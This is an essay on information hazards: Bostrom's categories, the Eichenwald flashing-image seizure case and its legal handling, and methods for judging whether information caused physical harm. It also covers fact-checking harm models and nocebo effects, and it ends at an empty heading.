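# Information hazards: how to tell whether information causes physical harm, and the evidence for direct links

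## What is an information hazard?

An information hazard, often shortened to infohazard, is a risk that comes from spreading true information that could hurt people or help someone hurt them. Common examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal virus and the design of a nuclear bomb, but the hours when a house is empty would also qualify. The term comes from philosophy and the study of catastrophic risk, and researchers in biology, computer security and artificial intelligence have since adopted it.

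More precisely, an information hazard is the risk created when someone spreads true facts, or might spread them, and those facts "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". This standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), and the same wording appears in an earlier draft (Bostrom, 2009). Bostrom uses "harm" very broadly, to cover anything from a spoiled film ending to a nuclear war. Whether, and how often, such risks lead to injury or death is a narrower, factual question.

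### The parts of the definition

Bostrom considers only true information, in the ordinary sense of "true". He leaves out false information because many of its dangers are obvious. For example, people can be harmed by believing that a cancer-causing drug is safe, or that a safe drug causes cancer.

He also excludes commands. A dictator who orders an invasion conveys information in a sense, and many people may die as a result, but the harm comes from the army obeying the order rather than from anything it learns.

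Bostrom also excludes harm that somebody inflicts rightly. If the police learn where a criminal is hiding and arrest him, the information has hurt the criminal, but Bostrom does not count this as a risk if the arrest is a good thing. He concedes that the criminal, from his own point of view, faces an information hazard. The exclusion makes the label partly a moral judgement, since two observers can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to apply it. Anyone who asks only about causes can ignore the exclusion, because a tip-off leads to an arrest in much the same way as it leads to a burglary.

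A hazard is a risk of harm, so a person can correctly call something an information hazard without any evidence that it ever hurt anyone. The research group Convergence Analysis points out that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. When nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, the group prefers the term "potential information hazard", and it advises against applying the label to, for example, all biological research. An editor of the *Information hazard* entry on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement, corrected its description of the information itself as potentially dangerous. The editor thought this misleading because sometimes the facts are already public and the danger comes from drawing attention to them.

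The phrase "cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm" covers two routes. Information may directly harm the person who receives it, as when bad news causes distress. It may also help someone cause harm, as when a clandestine chemist works from a published drug paper. The second route always depends on another person's decision, which makes it harder to trace.

Bostrom catalogues the ways in which information can do harm, but says he does not try to determine how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits. He suggests that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though no hazard existed, because the benefits may far outweigh the harms. Many of his examples are invented to illustrate a concept, and a long list of possible harms is not evidence that actual harms are frequent.

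### Six ways for dangerous information to travel

Bostrom sorts hazards first by the form in which information passes between people, and he distinguishes six of these "modes".

A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without such details. For example, the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and demonstrating that a bomb is possible can make others more likely to succeed in building one. Any later investigation therefore has to establish whether an attacker needed the details or only the idea, because keeping a blueprint secret would not have prevented an attack that required only the idea.

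An *attention hazard* can arise even when the information is already public. An adversary has many possible methods of doing harm and must search among them, so anyone who singles out the most potent ones shortens the search. Bostrom suggests that public debate about defences against viral attack may signal to an enemy that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. Clumsy attempts at secrecy can also draw attention to information. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom describes as rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

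Bostrom thinks people easily overlook the other modes. A *template hazard* comes from imitation, often unconscious, as when a child picks up the habits of delinquent friends. A *signalling hazard* comes from what a message reveals about its sender. For example, a scholar who works on a topic popular with cranks may look like a crank, so able people avoid topics that would benefit from their work. An *evocation hazard* comes from how information is presented. A vivid account of an event can trigger psychological processes that the same facts in dry prose would not. If that is right, two news reports of one death could contain identical facts and still differ in how dangerous they are, which researchers can test.

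### The types that can end in bodily harm

Bostrom also classifies information hazards by their effects, listing more than two dozen types. Most involve lost money, damaged reputations, failing markets or spoiled enjoyment, but a minority can cause serious physical harm or death.

The simplest kind is the *enemy hazard*, in which an opponent learns something and becomes stronger. A burglar who knows where the money is and when the owner will be home has a better chance of success. Similarly, an army's enemies may steal the plans of a new weapon or copy it after seeing it in use. In what Bostrom calls a *development hazard*, progress in a whole field creates dangerous abilities, whoever the opponents are. His example is physics before 1945 and the deaths of perhaps 200,000 people at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Bostrom acknowledges that the physics led to these deaths only through other steps,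 including a vast wartime project and President Truman's decision to use the bomb.

A *knowing-too-much hazard* threatens people who become targets because of what they know. Bostrom gives the example of two doctors who declined to sign a false death certificate for Nadezhda Alliluyeva, Stalin's second wife. She died in 1932, apparently by suicide, but officials attributed her death to appendicitis. A court later sentenced the doctors to death in an allegedly unrelated trial, and they were executed. The link between their knowledge and their deaths is uncertain, even though Bostrom picked the case for its clarity. He also mentions the Khmer Rouge, who meant to exterminate Cambodia's entire intellectual class, but warns in a footnote that large historical episodes like this have many causes, and that dangerous knowledge is at most one contributing factor.

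An *ideological hazard* is information that does damage by combining with false or incomplete beliefs. Bostrom imagines Bob, who will do whatever his scripture commands but has not yet read the line "Thou shalt drink sea water". Telling him about the line gives him true information about the text, and it may lead him to harm himself.

A *role model hazard* is the danger of being influenced by a bad example. Bostrom cites the "Werther effect", named after the wave of suicides said to have followed Goethe's 1774 novel, and later studies linking press reports of prominent suicides to further deaths. His definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so news reports of real deaths fit it much better than a novel does.

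Computer systems also create hazards, since a malfunction or an attack can hurt outsiders who depend on them. In a *neuropsychological hazard*, information has a bad effect because of the particular way human brains work. Bostrom's real-world example is photosensitive epilepsy, which is a hard case for his own definition.

### Harm to the knower, harm to others, and a quarrel over names

Some of these types hurt the person who acquires the information, as when Bob drinks the sea water. Others hurt third parties. A bomb design, for example, is seldom much of a danger to the engineer who reads it. This distinction affects how researchers can gather evidence. If the information endangers the person who learns it, researchers can in principle tell some people a fact, withhold it from others and compare what happens to them. If the harm depends on that person attacking someone else, no such trial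 is possible, and investigators must also establish that the attacker was willing and able to act, and that the information made a difference.

Some people now use "infohazard" to mean only information that harms the person who knows it. This use may appeal to them partly because fiction has a tradition of images and ideas that kill anyone who perceives them. Convergence Analysis considers the narrow use a mistake because it covers only a subset of what Bostrom described and leaves out the large technological dangers for which the concept is most useful. The group prefers to call information that harms its knower a "knowledge hazard" or "direct information hazard", but admits that neither term is established.

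The meaning of "memetic hazard" is more disputed. A meme, in the original sense, is an idea or habit that spreads from mind to mind. In online discussions, some people use "memetic hazard" for information that harms the person who knows it, a sense that comes partly from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative horror-fiction project. Others find this unintuitive and would reserve the term for ideas, true or false, that do harm partly because they are catchy and change as they spread. One blogger who had proposed the first usage switched to "cognitohazard" after an objection like this. Defenders of the first, older usage reply that giving a familiar term a new meaning confuses everyone, and that a category that includes falsehoods is of little use because people already know falsehoods are harmful.

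Bostrom's broad sense of "infohazard" is better than the narrow sense, which would exclude a published weapon design. The choice between them makes little substantive difference, and anyone who uses the word still has to specify who the information is supposed to harm.

### Three hard cases

Bostrom's burglar is hypothetical, but a real attacker used true information against the American journalist Kurt Eichenwald. Eichenwald has epilepsy and had written about it publicly. In December 2016, a Twitter user sent him a rapidly flashing animated image with a message saying he deserved a seizure for his posts, and Eichenwald had a severe one. Police traced the account to John Rivello. According to Raw Story's *Trump-loving troll who attacked veteran reporter Kurt Eichenwald will plead guilty* (2019), they also found a list of epilepsy triggers and a screen capture showing Eichenwald's address.

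The list Rivello saved may have been entirely accurate, and doctors and patients need such lists to prevent seizures. The case still falls within the definition, because accurate information can enable someone to cause harm whatever its author intended. It is far less clear how much the list helped Rivello. Two months before the attack, Eichenwald had described in *Newsweek* an earlier attempt to provoke a seizure with a strobing video, which failed because he dropped the device in time. Readers of that article could have learned both the method and the target. The definition cannot settle whether Rivello would have succeeded without the list, which is a question about causation.

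Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information. If a message spreads through a town falsely accusing a stranger of kidnapping children, and a crowd beats him to death, the message is not an information hazard under this definition, however directly it led to his death. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a survey led by the AI company DeepMind, quotes Bostrom's definition and lists "information hazards" and "misinformation harms" under separate headings. An accurate answer to a suicidal user who asks about methods goes under the first heading, and wrong medical advice goes under the second. The distinction matters in practice because making a model more accurate reduces its false answers but not its dangerous true ones.

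However, a writer can turn a false claim into a true one by adding "people believe that", and the harm may be the same. If a newspaper accurately reports that many residents suspect the stranger, the report is true even though the suspicion is false, and the crowd may behave just as before. Bob's scripture is a similar case, since it involves a true report of a bad command.

**A flashing image can trigger a seizure in someone with photosensitive epilepsy.** *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* describes the condition as a reflex epilepsy, in which particular stimuli reliably set off seizures. A photosensitive person's brain is hyperexcitable, and a seizure begins when the stimulus excites a critical population of neurons in the visual cortex. An often-cited estimate is that 1 person in 4,000 has the condition.

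By 1997, researchers had known for decades that television could trigger seizures. Jeavons and Harding described the main features in the 1970s, according to *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society* (Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri, 2026). In December 1997, an episode of the Japanese cartoon *Pokémon* showed several seconds of rapidly alternating coloured light. Bostrom reports that 685 children were taken to hospital by ambulance, with no reported long-term damage, and notes that some of the viewers with milder symptoms may have suffered from mass hysteria. *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* reports that 76% of the cases were first-ever seizures, so most of these people had no earlier seizure to warn them. Broadcasters in many countries now follow limits on flashing material, and *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* links the new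 rules to a fall in television seizures in Japan.

But a flash may not count as *information*, because it is neither true nor false and nobody has to understand it. The US District Court for the District of Maryland considered a similar question in *Eichenwald v. Rivello* (2018), when Rivello argued that sending an image involved no physical contact and so could not be battery. Chief Judge James Bredar took the facts as Eichenwald alleged them, as judges must at that stage, and rejected the argument because light from the screen had touched the retina. The words on the image were irrelevant to the seizure, and kind words or abstract shapes would have had the same effect. In a footnote he compared the act to throwing the computer at the victim's head. Roberts (2017) reported in *Fortune* that a Texas grand jury had taken a similar view, naming a tweet and an image file in its indictment among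 the components of a deadly weapon. Rivello later had to pay $100,000 in damages, according to *Battery in the Age of Technology* (Lynch, 2023).

British law also treats flashing images separately from lies. Section 183 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, in force since 31 January 2024, makes it an offence to send flashing images electronically with the intention of harming someone with epilepsy. An image counts as a "flashing image" if it carries a risk of seizure, regardless of its meaning or truth. The campaign for the offence began after people flooded the Epilepsy Society's profile with such images during a fundraiser by eight-year-old Zach. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that Zach was unharmed but that others reported seizures. The government's announcement, *Cyberflashing, epilepsy-trolling and fake news to put online abusers behind bars*, lists a different new offence for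 fake news that aims to cause non-trivial physical or psychological harm.

Judge Bredar's reasoning is persuasive, and it counts against Bostrom's choice of example. The flash is a physical stimulus delivered through a screen. The facts that flashing light can trigger seizures and that Eichenwald has epilepsy do fit the definition, as does information about where to reach him. So although the *Pokémon* episode is excellent evidence that a broadcast can injure people, it provides very little evidence that true information can.

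### Why false information still counts as evidence

Bostrom's definition excludes rumours, hoaxes and deliberate deception, but studies of them are still worth considering because they include some of the best evidence about how information causes harm.

A publication leads to an injury through a chain of steps: someone encounters the information, absorbs it, is able and willing to act on it, acts, and a person gets hurt. Some harms happen because people believe the information, whether or not it is true. The crowd in the hypothetical town would have gone through the same steps if the stranger had been guilty. Similarly, in the nocebo effect, people develop symptoms because they expect them, not because of the substance they took. Patients warned about nausea may feel sick, and their expectation feels the same to them whether or not the drug can cause nausea.

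The effects of a false warning are easier to isolate in an experiment than those of a true one. If experimenters give two groups of volunteers the same inert pill but warn only one group about a side effect, any excess of symptoms in that group must come from the warning, because the pill itself can't cause them. When the warning is true and the drug is active, the drug may be producing the symptoms too.

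Studies of false beliefs reveal very little about instructions and other technical information, such as published chemistry, weapon designs or software flaws, because this information is dangerous only when it is correct. A would-be poisoner with a false recipe, for example, may end up with nothing poisonous. The studies may show who is willing to attempt harm, which is one step in the causal chain, but not whether the information would have made the attempt succeed.

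## What would show that information caused a physical harm?

Anyone who says that information caused an injury is making two claims. The first is that the information reached somebody and led, step by step, to the injury. The second is that the injury would not have happened without it. Evidence for the first is often much better than evidence for the second.

### The chain from publication to injury

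Any link in the causal chain can fail while the others hold, and each needs its own evidence.

Browser histories, download logs, library loans and books seized in a search can show that a person encountered a piece of information. This evidence is usually the easiest to get, but it is also the weakest, since people save far more than they read. The person must also have encountered the information before the harm occurred. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) treats this order as the only indispensable condition for a causal effect in an individual. A file downloaded the day after an attack cannot have contributed to it. A download in the week before is suggestive, but a person already planning an attack will look for instructions then, so the plan may explain the download.

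The best evidence that someone learned from a particular text is a mistake copied from it. Two people who work out a method independently may well arrive at the same correct steps, because those are the steps that work, but they are unlikely to make the same odd error. A notebook that repeats a misprint from a paper is much stronger evidence that its owner learned from that paper than a notebook with the correct version would be.

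A person's purchases, training and earlier failures help show whether they were able to act. Having the instructions doesn't prove they could follow them, because written instructions often leave out tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice. If someone failed several times, read a certain document and then succeeded, that sequence is about the best evidence a single case can provide that the document contributed.

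Diaries, threats and past violence are evidence about whether a person was willing to cause harm, and they also help to identify what the information contributed. Someone who had threatened a neighbour for years before finding a manual did not get the motive from it, though he may have got the method. A news report about an earlier attack may instead give a motive to a reader who already knew how to carry one out.

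Doctors and forensic scientists assess the last link, from act to injury. Höfler notes that a single observation usually can't objectively show what caused an outcome, but gives ballistics as an exception because an examiner can match a bullet in a body to a particular gun. Even then, the victim might have died of sudden heart failure as the gun went off, which an autopsy can check. Information leaves no trace in the body, so the closest equivalent to a ballistic match is a mistake copied from the source.

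The probabilities of the links also multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paper describes a dangerous method and that ten people who want to hurt someone read it. Five of them already knew the method. Of the other five, only one has the skill and materials to use it, and half of the people in that position make an attempt. The expected number of attempts due to the paper is 10 × 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/2, or 0.5. That is an average of one extra attempt for every two such papers, and some of those attempts would hurt nobody.

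The five readers who already knew the method may also attack. If they are as able and determined as the others, they would add an average of 0.5 attempts. An observer would then see an average of one attempt per paper, always by someone who had read it. In half of these cases, the paper would have made no difference.

An error in any one of the fractions changes the answer by the same factor. If only one reader in fifty can use the method, the expected number falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Publishers can often count readers, but they seldom have data on the later steps. Each fraction must also apply to the people who completed the earlier steps. The most determined readers may be the most likely to acquire the skill, in which case multiplying averages for all ten readers would give too low a figure.

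### Would it have happened anyway?

Under the counterfactual test, information caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives a formal version, in which an exposure caused an outcome if both occurred and the outcome would not have occurred without the exposure. The imagined case without the exposure must match the real one in everything else up to the moment of exposure.

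Investigators still have to choose what to compare the exposure with. Dawid and colleagues imagine Ann, who took two aspirins for a headache. She might otherwise have taken none, taken three, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head, and the effect of the two aspirins may differ with each alternative. Similarly, a dangerous paper might never have appeared, or might have appeared without its methods section or two years later. If the attacker needed only the general idea, the attack depended on the paper but not on the methods section. Two people who disagree about whether "the paper" caused an attack may have different alternatives in mind.

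The test identifies *a* cause, and there may be many. Dawid and colleagues give the example of Ted, who smoked for 20 years, lived beside a busy road and developed lung cancer. His smoking and the polluted air may both have caused the cancer, so the probabilities of the two claims can add up to more than 1. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes each case of a disease as the product of several component causes that are sufficient together and all of which are needed. A poisoning might likewise require a grievance, a substance, access to the victim and some knowledge. If any of these were missing, nobody would be poisoned. A killer's hatred can therefore be a cause of a death without ruling out a book as another cause.

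The test gives an awkward result when an attacker has several sources and any one would have been enough. Suppose he studied two such manuals. If one had not existed, he would have relied on the other, so under the test neither manual caused the attack, even though he learned the method from them. It is more sensible to ask what would have happened with neither manual. The answer may be that open access to the method made the attack possible, but that withdrawing one manual would have achieved nothing. An editor deciding about a single manuscript needs to know whether withholding it would make a difference, while a historian of the attack may care more about the role of open access.

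A related problem arises when the attacker used only one manual but another was available that he never opened. Copied mistakes may prove beyond doubt which one he used, but this is a case of counterfactual possession, meaning that he would have obtained the knowledge anyway. In the Rivello case, Eichenwald's own *Newsweek* article may have been a backup source for the saved list of seizure triggers. Anyone who argues that a backup would have supplied the knowledge should have to show that it was good enough and that this particular attacker would have found it. Showing that the facts were somewhere on the internet isn't enough, because a person with little time or training may never find them or may not recognise them.

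Sometimes information only makes a harm happen sooner, which a simple count of harms can miss. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two people exposed to some danger and their two unexposed twins. One exposed person dies early in the study, that person's twin dies later but before the study ends, and the other pair survives. One person in each group has died, so a simple comparison of risks shows no effect, even though the exposure shortened one person's life. Similarly, a paper might let an attacker do this year what he would otherwise have managed in five years' time, and a count of attacks taken after ten years would miss the difference.

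Information can also make a harm worse. Suppose an attacker would have injured two people without instructions but injures ten with them. An investigator who asks only whether the *attack* would have happened anyway will answer yes and miss the eight additional injuries. It is better to ask whether each injury, if they can be considered separately, would have happened without the instructions, and if so, when.

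### One case and many cases

Nobody can observe the same person at the same moment both with and without a piece of information, so researchers compare groups instead. But what they learn about a group does not necessarily apply to any one of its members.

Dawid and colleagues show why with the example of Ann, who took aspirin for a headache and recovered. They suppose that in a large randomised trial on people like her, 30% of those who took aspirin recovered, against 12% of those who did not. Someone with a new headache can use these figures to decide whether to take aspirin. But Ann wants to know whether the aspirin caused her recovery or whether she would have recovered anyway, which is a different question.

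The trial can only narrow the probability that aspirin cured Ann to between 60% and 100%. Out of 100 people like Ann, 30 would recover with aspirin and 12 would recover without it. If aspirin never prevents a recovery, the 12 are all among the 30, so the pill cured the other 18, or 60% of the 30. But aspirin might prevent recovery in some people. In the most extreme case, none of the 12 are among the 30, so the pill cured all 30. A bigger trial would not narrow the range, because the uncertainty does not come from the sample size.

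Other data can narrow it. Suppose that outside the trial, where people choose for themselves, 12% of the whole population both go without aspirin and recover. The trial showed that only 12% would recover without aspirin, so this group includes everyone who would. Anyone who took aspirin and recovered therefore needed it, and the probability rises to 100%. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) derives new bounds for cases where researchers can also observe a step between exposure and outcome. Harm from information usually involves several such steps, so records of what people read and understood could be valuable even in a statistical study.

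All of this requires enough people to compare. Thousands of patients may read the same leaflet and millions of viewers may see the same broadcast, but a published weapon design may be followed by one attack or none. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter in a manual on scientific evidence, discusses false negatives and statistical power. A study with very few events has little power, meaning that it would probably miss a real effect. Investigators of rare attacks therefore mostly have to rely on the details of single cases, and a failure to find a statistical link is weak evidence that there is none.

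### When the risk has doubled

Where researchers can compare groups, they often report a relative risk (RR), the rate of harm among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed. From this they can calculate the attributable fraction, which is the share of harm among the exposed that exceeds what one would expect without exposure:

(RR − 1) / RR

Suppose 100 people per million die in a certain way each year, but the rate is 125 per million among those exposed to some kind of news coverage. The relative risk is 1.25, and the attributable fraction is 0.25/1.25, or 20%, because 25 of the 125 deaths are above the expected 100. If the rate among the exposed were 200 per million, the relative risk would be 2 and the attributable fraction 50%.

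An effect of 1.25 would mean 1,500 additional deaths a year among 60 million exposed people. But if the attributable fraction is taken as the probability that the coverage caused any given death, each death among the exposed had a four-in-five chance of happening anyway. Researchers could therefore be confident that the coverage caused 1,500 deaths without being able to identify which ones.

When the relative risk is above 2, the probability that exposure caused a given case is above 50%. Civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, and *Causality and Association* (2007) describes doubled risk as a rule of thumb for them, though courts require more when the alleged cause is somebody's words. The rule gives strange results near the threshold. If each family sues separately, they all lose at a relative risk of 1.9, although the exposure caused 47% of the deaths, and they all win at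 2.1, although 48% of the deaths would have happened anyway.

These calculations treat the attributable fraction as the probability that exposure caused a given case, which is correct only under certain assumptions. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) identifies two: no confounding, meaning that the exposed and unexposed groups would have fared alike if neither had been exposed, and monotonicity, meaning that the exposure never prevents the harm in anyone. *Causes of Effects via a Bayesian Model Selection Procedure* (2018) warns that neither is easy to defend. Random assignment makes the first reasonable, but it is weak for observational data, and researchers usually cannot verify the second.

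Both assumptions are especially doubtful for information. People choose what to read, and those who seek out accounts of violence may already differ from those who avoid them. Monotonicity would fail if a report of a suicide moved one reader towards suicide and prompted another to ask for help. The net increase in deaths would then be smaller than the number the report caused, because the report would also have prevented some deaths.

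Without monotonicity, the attributable fraction is only a minimum. For a rare harm with a relative risk of 1.25, the group data are compatible with any probability of causation from 20% to 100%. So a relative risk below 2 does not show that the exposure probably made no difference in a given case, as *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) also notes. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, adds that the estimate applies only if nothing sets the individual apart from the group, and that a court must weigh it alongside all the other evidence. If someone had saved a news article and copied an unusual detail from it, the probability for that case could be far above 20%.

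Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, says that equating the two quantities without these qualifications is one of the most common errors expert witnesses make, and found that the error had entered judicial precedents and legislation. If a harm would have happened anyway and was only hastened, the relative risk can also be too low, which favours whoever is accused of causing the harm.

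### Bradford Hill's viewpoints

Anyone using a relative risk in this way must first decide whether the association behind it is causal. In 1965 the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped link smoking with lung cancer, proposed nine "viewpoints" for making that judgement. He designed them for diseases and workplaces and did not intend them as a checklist. Some suit information much better than others.

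| Viewpoint | Question | Fit with information |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the harm much commoner among the exposed? | Good for leaflets and broadcasts; attacks are usually too rare to give a rate |
| Consistency | Do studies in different places agree? | Good for repeated exposures, poor for a single attack |
| Specificity | Does the exposure go with one particular harm? | Good for methods, poor for motives |
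| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Indispensable |
| Gradient | Does more exposure bring more harm? | Reasonable for news coverage, poor for instructions |
| Plausibility | Is there a credible mechanism? | Too easy to satisfy |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit the other known facts? | Useful, for instance in checking places the information never reached |
| Experiment | Does the harm change when someone changes the exposure? | Excellent where a trial is ethical |
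| Analogy | Do similar exposures have similar effects? | Weak |

The gradient is the criterion that most clearly doesn't fit information. A heavier smoker inhales more smoke, but reading a set of instructions ten times does not give someone ten times the dose. One reading may be enough, and after that the danger depends on what the reader can do. The gradient makes more sense for news coverage, where researchers can check whether more reports, or more prominent ones, precede more deaths.

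Specificity can be very strong evidence that information influenced the method of harm, but it is poor evidence that information influenced the motive, since hatred and despair have many sources and outcomes. If reports describe an unusual method, and deaths by that method then rise while deaths by other methods stay level, a general worsening of people's lives would not easily explain the pattern.

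Plausibility should count for less here than it does in medicine. A toxicologist's proposed mechanism has to fit a good deal of established chemistry, but almost anyone can tell a believable story about a violent man changed by a violent book, and the story will sound just as believable if the book had no effect. Arguments from analogy have a similar weakness. If one published recipe helped a criminal, that is a reason to look at others, but the next one may require skills that few criminals have.

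### A model for false claims

Fact-checkers also have to judge which information causes harm, because more false claims circulate than they can check and they want to deal with the harmful ones first. In *Fake News* (2025), Peter Cunliffe-Jones, a former reporter who founded the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, reviewed 250 case studies over four years. He compared false claims that had contributed to harm with similar-looking ones that had not, and built a model from the differences.

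Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, sets out its three questions:

1. Would the claim, if believed, give people a substantially false understanding? A report of an air crash that names the wrong type of aircraft would not. A report that names the wrong winner of an election would.
2. Do enough people believe the claim to cause a specific harm if they act on it?
3. Do those believers have the capacity and the motivation to act, either now or later if they keep hearing the claim?

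A claim has to pass all three. Earlier research must also show that claims of its kind have contributed to such harm. Cunliffe-Jones does not count a false belief in itself, or brief fear or anger, as a harm. He allows a few exceptions in which a claim can do harm without being believed. For example, a false accusation can damage a traumatised person's mental health even if nobody believes it, and sensational bait can spread a computer virus to people who are only curious.

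The number of believers that counts as "enough" depends on the harm. A boycott or a changed election result requires thousands of people to act, while violence may require only one. In 2016, many thousands of Americans believed "Pizzagate", a conspiracy theory that powerful people were abusing children in the cellar of a pizza restaurant in Washington, DC. Nearly all of them stayed at home, but one man went to the restaurant and fired a gun inside. Nobody was hurt, and a court later sentenced the gunman to four years in prison.

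The Pizzagate gunman acted because of the conspiracy theory, and it is hard to imagine him attacking that restaurant without it. But a randomly chosen believer was very unlikely to do anything similar, so the causal link was clear in the gunman's case and extremely weak on average. The size of the audience mattered because it raised the chance of including someone who would attack.

For other harms, who the information reaches matters more than how many people it reaches. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the molecular biologist Peter Duesberg's false theory that HIV does not cause AIDS. Very few South Africans had heard of it in 2000, but one of them was President Thabo Mbeki, who changed national health policy because of it, with disastrous results.

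The same study, by the University of Westminster and the British charity Full Fact, applied the model to 112 items that Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026. All were false in some respect, and all involved the possible use of AI to create or alter content. The researchers judged that 46 of them had a substantive potential for harm and that 66 had little or none. The 66 failed at different points:

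| Reason for little or no potential | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only narrowly inaccurate | 17 | A fake picture of Nicolás Maduro in US custody, at a time when he really was in US custody |
| Action on the claim would not matter | 19 | A sports car that supposedly survived the Los Angeles fires |
| Too few believers | 24 | A cruise ship dumping sewage, which most commenters recognised as fake |
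| Believers lacked the capacity or motivation to act | 6 | A burning Burj Khalifa, which people in Dubai could see was not on fire |

The researchers asked the questions in order and stopped at the first one an item failed, so the last row probably understates how often believers could do nothing harmful. Popularity was a poor guide to the potential for harm. The cruise-ship video had more than 1.8 million views, and most items with at least a million views had little or no such potential.

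The figure of 46 covers financial loss, distrust of the police and shifts in political attitudes as well as bodily harm, and only a few items bear directly on bodily harm. Two images, one of a supposed migrant mob in a Birmingham hospital and one of an attack on migrant boats, could trigger or justify violence. A video with a faked health expert promoted supplements that might harm women going through the menopause. Another image mocked Arsen Ostrovsky, who had been injured in the Bondi Beach shooting. The researchers thought it could have provoked enough abuse to damage his health, but found no evidence that it did.

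The researchers say that "potential" means the conditions for harm were in place, and that further research would have to establish whether any harm occurred. The figure of 46 in 112 can't be generalised to all AI-generated falsehoods, because Full Fact chooses claims that seem worth checking.

Nobody has yet shown that the model's forecasts are accurate, and Cunliffe-Jones says they still need to be independently compared with real outcomes. A 2024 trial on 100 claims mainly tested whether fact-checkers could use the model, which involved answering seven questions before they checked a claim and fourteen afterwards. According to *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims*, an announcement from CAMRI, a University of Westminster research institute, two doctoral researchers who studied the trial thought the tools were useful but hard for different users to apply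 consistently. They also urged fact-checkers to keep records of the claims they judged harmless. Those records are important because a model that labelled every claim dangerous would never miss a harmful one, and a model's misses can be found only among the claims judged harmless. The model also requires a precedent, so it would miss the first claim to do a new kind of damage.

Fact-checkers have at least one other tool of this type, a framework called FABLE. Sehat and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Misinformation as a harm* after interviewing 23 fact-checkers from 15 countries, all of whom said they would prioritize misinformation that could cause physical harm. FABLE scores a message on social fragmentation, actionability, believability, likelihood of spread and exploitativeness. Actionability, the criterion most relevant to injury, covers whether a message calls on people to act, includes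 arrangements such as a date and time, and identifies a person or address in a way that exposes someone to direct harm. Four reviewers agreed that the framework matched their own understanding of harm, which is encouraging but does not test it against events.

Much of this applies to true information as well. An angry crowd can use a correct home address more easily than a wrong one, so FABLE's questions about actionability need no change. The third question in Cunliffe-Jones's model, about capacity and motivation, also applies unchanged and corresponds to the middle of the causal chain. The second question has to change a little, because a reader must understand a set of instructions as well as trust them enough to try them, and the relevant audience is the few people who want to do harm.

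His first question does not apply to technical information. A rumour that is wrong only in a narrow detail is less worrying because it still gives the public roughly the right idea, but roughly the right idea may be what a would-be attacker needs. The model also omits the important question of whether the people who might misuse technical information already have it or could easily get it elsewhere.

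### How the evidence misleads

Even a careful investigator's evidence is skewed in predictable ways, partly by hindsight. After an attack, police may search a thousand files on the attacker's computer and find the one that describes his method. The link between that file and the injury then looks obvious, but a day earlier it would have been one file among a thousand, and the attacker might still have used none of them.

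The same file can also look more important than it is when nobody knows how many harmless people had it. If eight out of ten attackers of some kind owned a certain book, but so did eight out of ten people with the same interests who never attacked anyone, the first figure doesn't suggest that the book led to the attacks. Police rarely search the homes of harmless readers, so the second figure is usually unknown. Anyone who reports how many attackers had read a text should also try to find out how many other people had.

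Secrecy can lead outsiders to count too few or too many cases of harm. An intelligence agency may never disclose a plot that it knows relied on published research, so a lack of public cases is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Officials may also claim that a publication helped an enemy but keep the evidence classified. Outsiders cannot check such a claim, and the officials may have reasons of their own for making it.

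Offenders' own accounts of what influenced them can be unreliable, even though only the offender knows what he was thinking. A defendant may blame a film or a website to reduce his own guilt, claim to have invented a method that he copied, or protect a friend who taught him. Even an honest offender may not know what influenced him. A diary from before the attack is usually better evidence than a statement at trial, unless its author expected the public to read it.

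## Can information injure the person who receives it?

Information can directly harm the person who receives it, with no attacker in between. The person hears or reads something, believes it, and their body or behaviour changes. These harms require the person to understand the message, unlike a seizure from a flashing image. Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can assign some messages at random.

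### How a warning can produce symptoms

The nocebo effect takes its name from the Latin for "I shall harm", by analogy with "placebo", "I shall please". *The Nocebo Effect*, a 2023 review, describes an early study of lumbar puncture, in which a doctor draws fluid from the spine with a needle. Seven of the 15 patients whom doctors told to expect a headache afterwards had one, compared with none of the 13 who were not warned.

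Several processes could produce a result like this. Anxiety about pain seems to release cholecystokinin, a chemical messenger that helps transmit pain signals, and drugs that block it also block the extra pain. People may also have learned from earlier treatments to associate taking medicine with feeling ill. Or the warning may change only how people explain their symptoms. Most people sometimes have headaches or feel tired, and someone who has just read a leaflet may blame the pill for an ordinary headache. *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions*, a 2026 systematic review, describes an experiment in which about a quarter of participants attributed symptoms to a medication that did not exist. These participants were much more likely than the others to intend to stop taking it.

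If patients warned about side effects report more symptoms, they may be suffering more, noticing more or blaming the drug more. A count of complaints can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Finasteride with and without the warning

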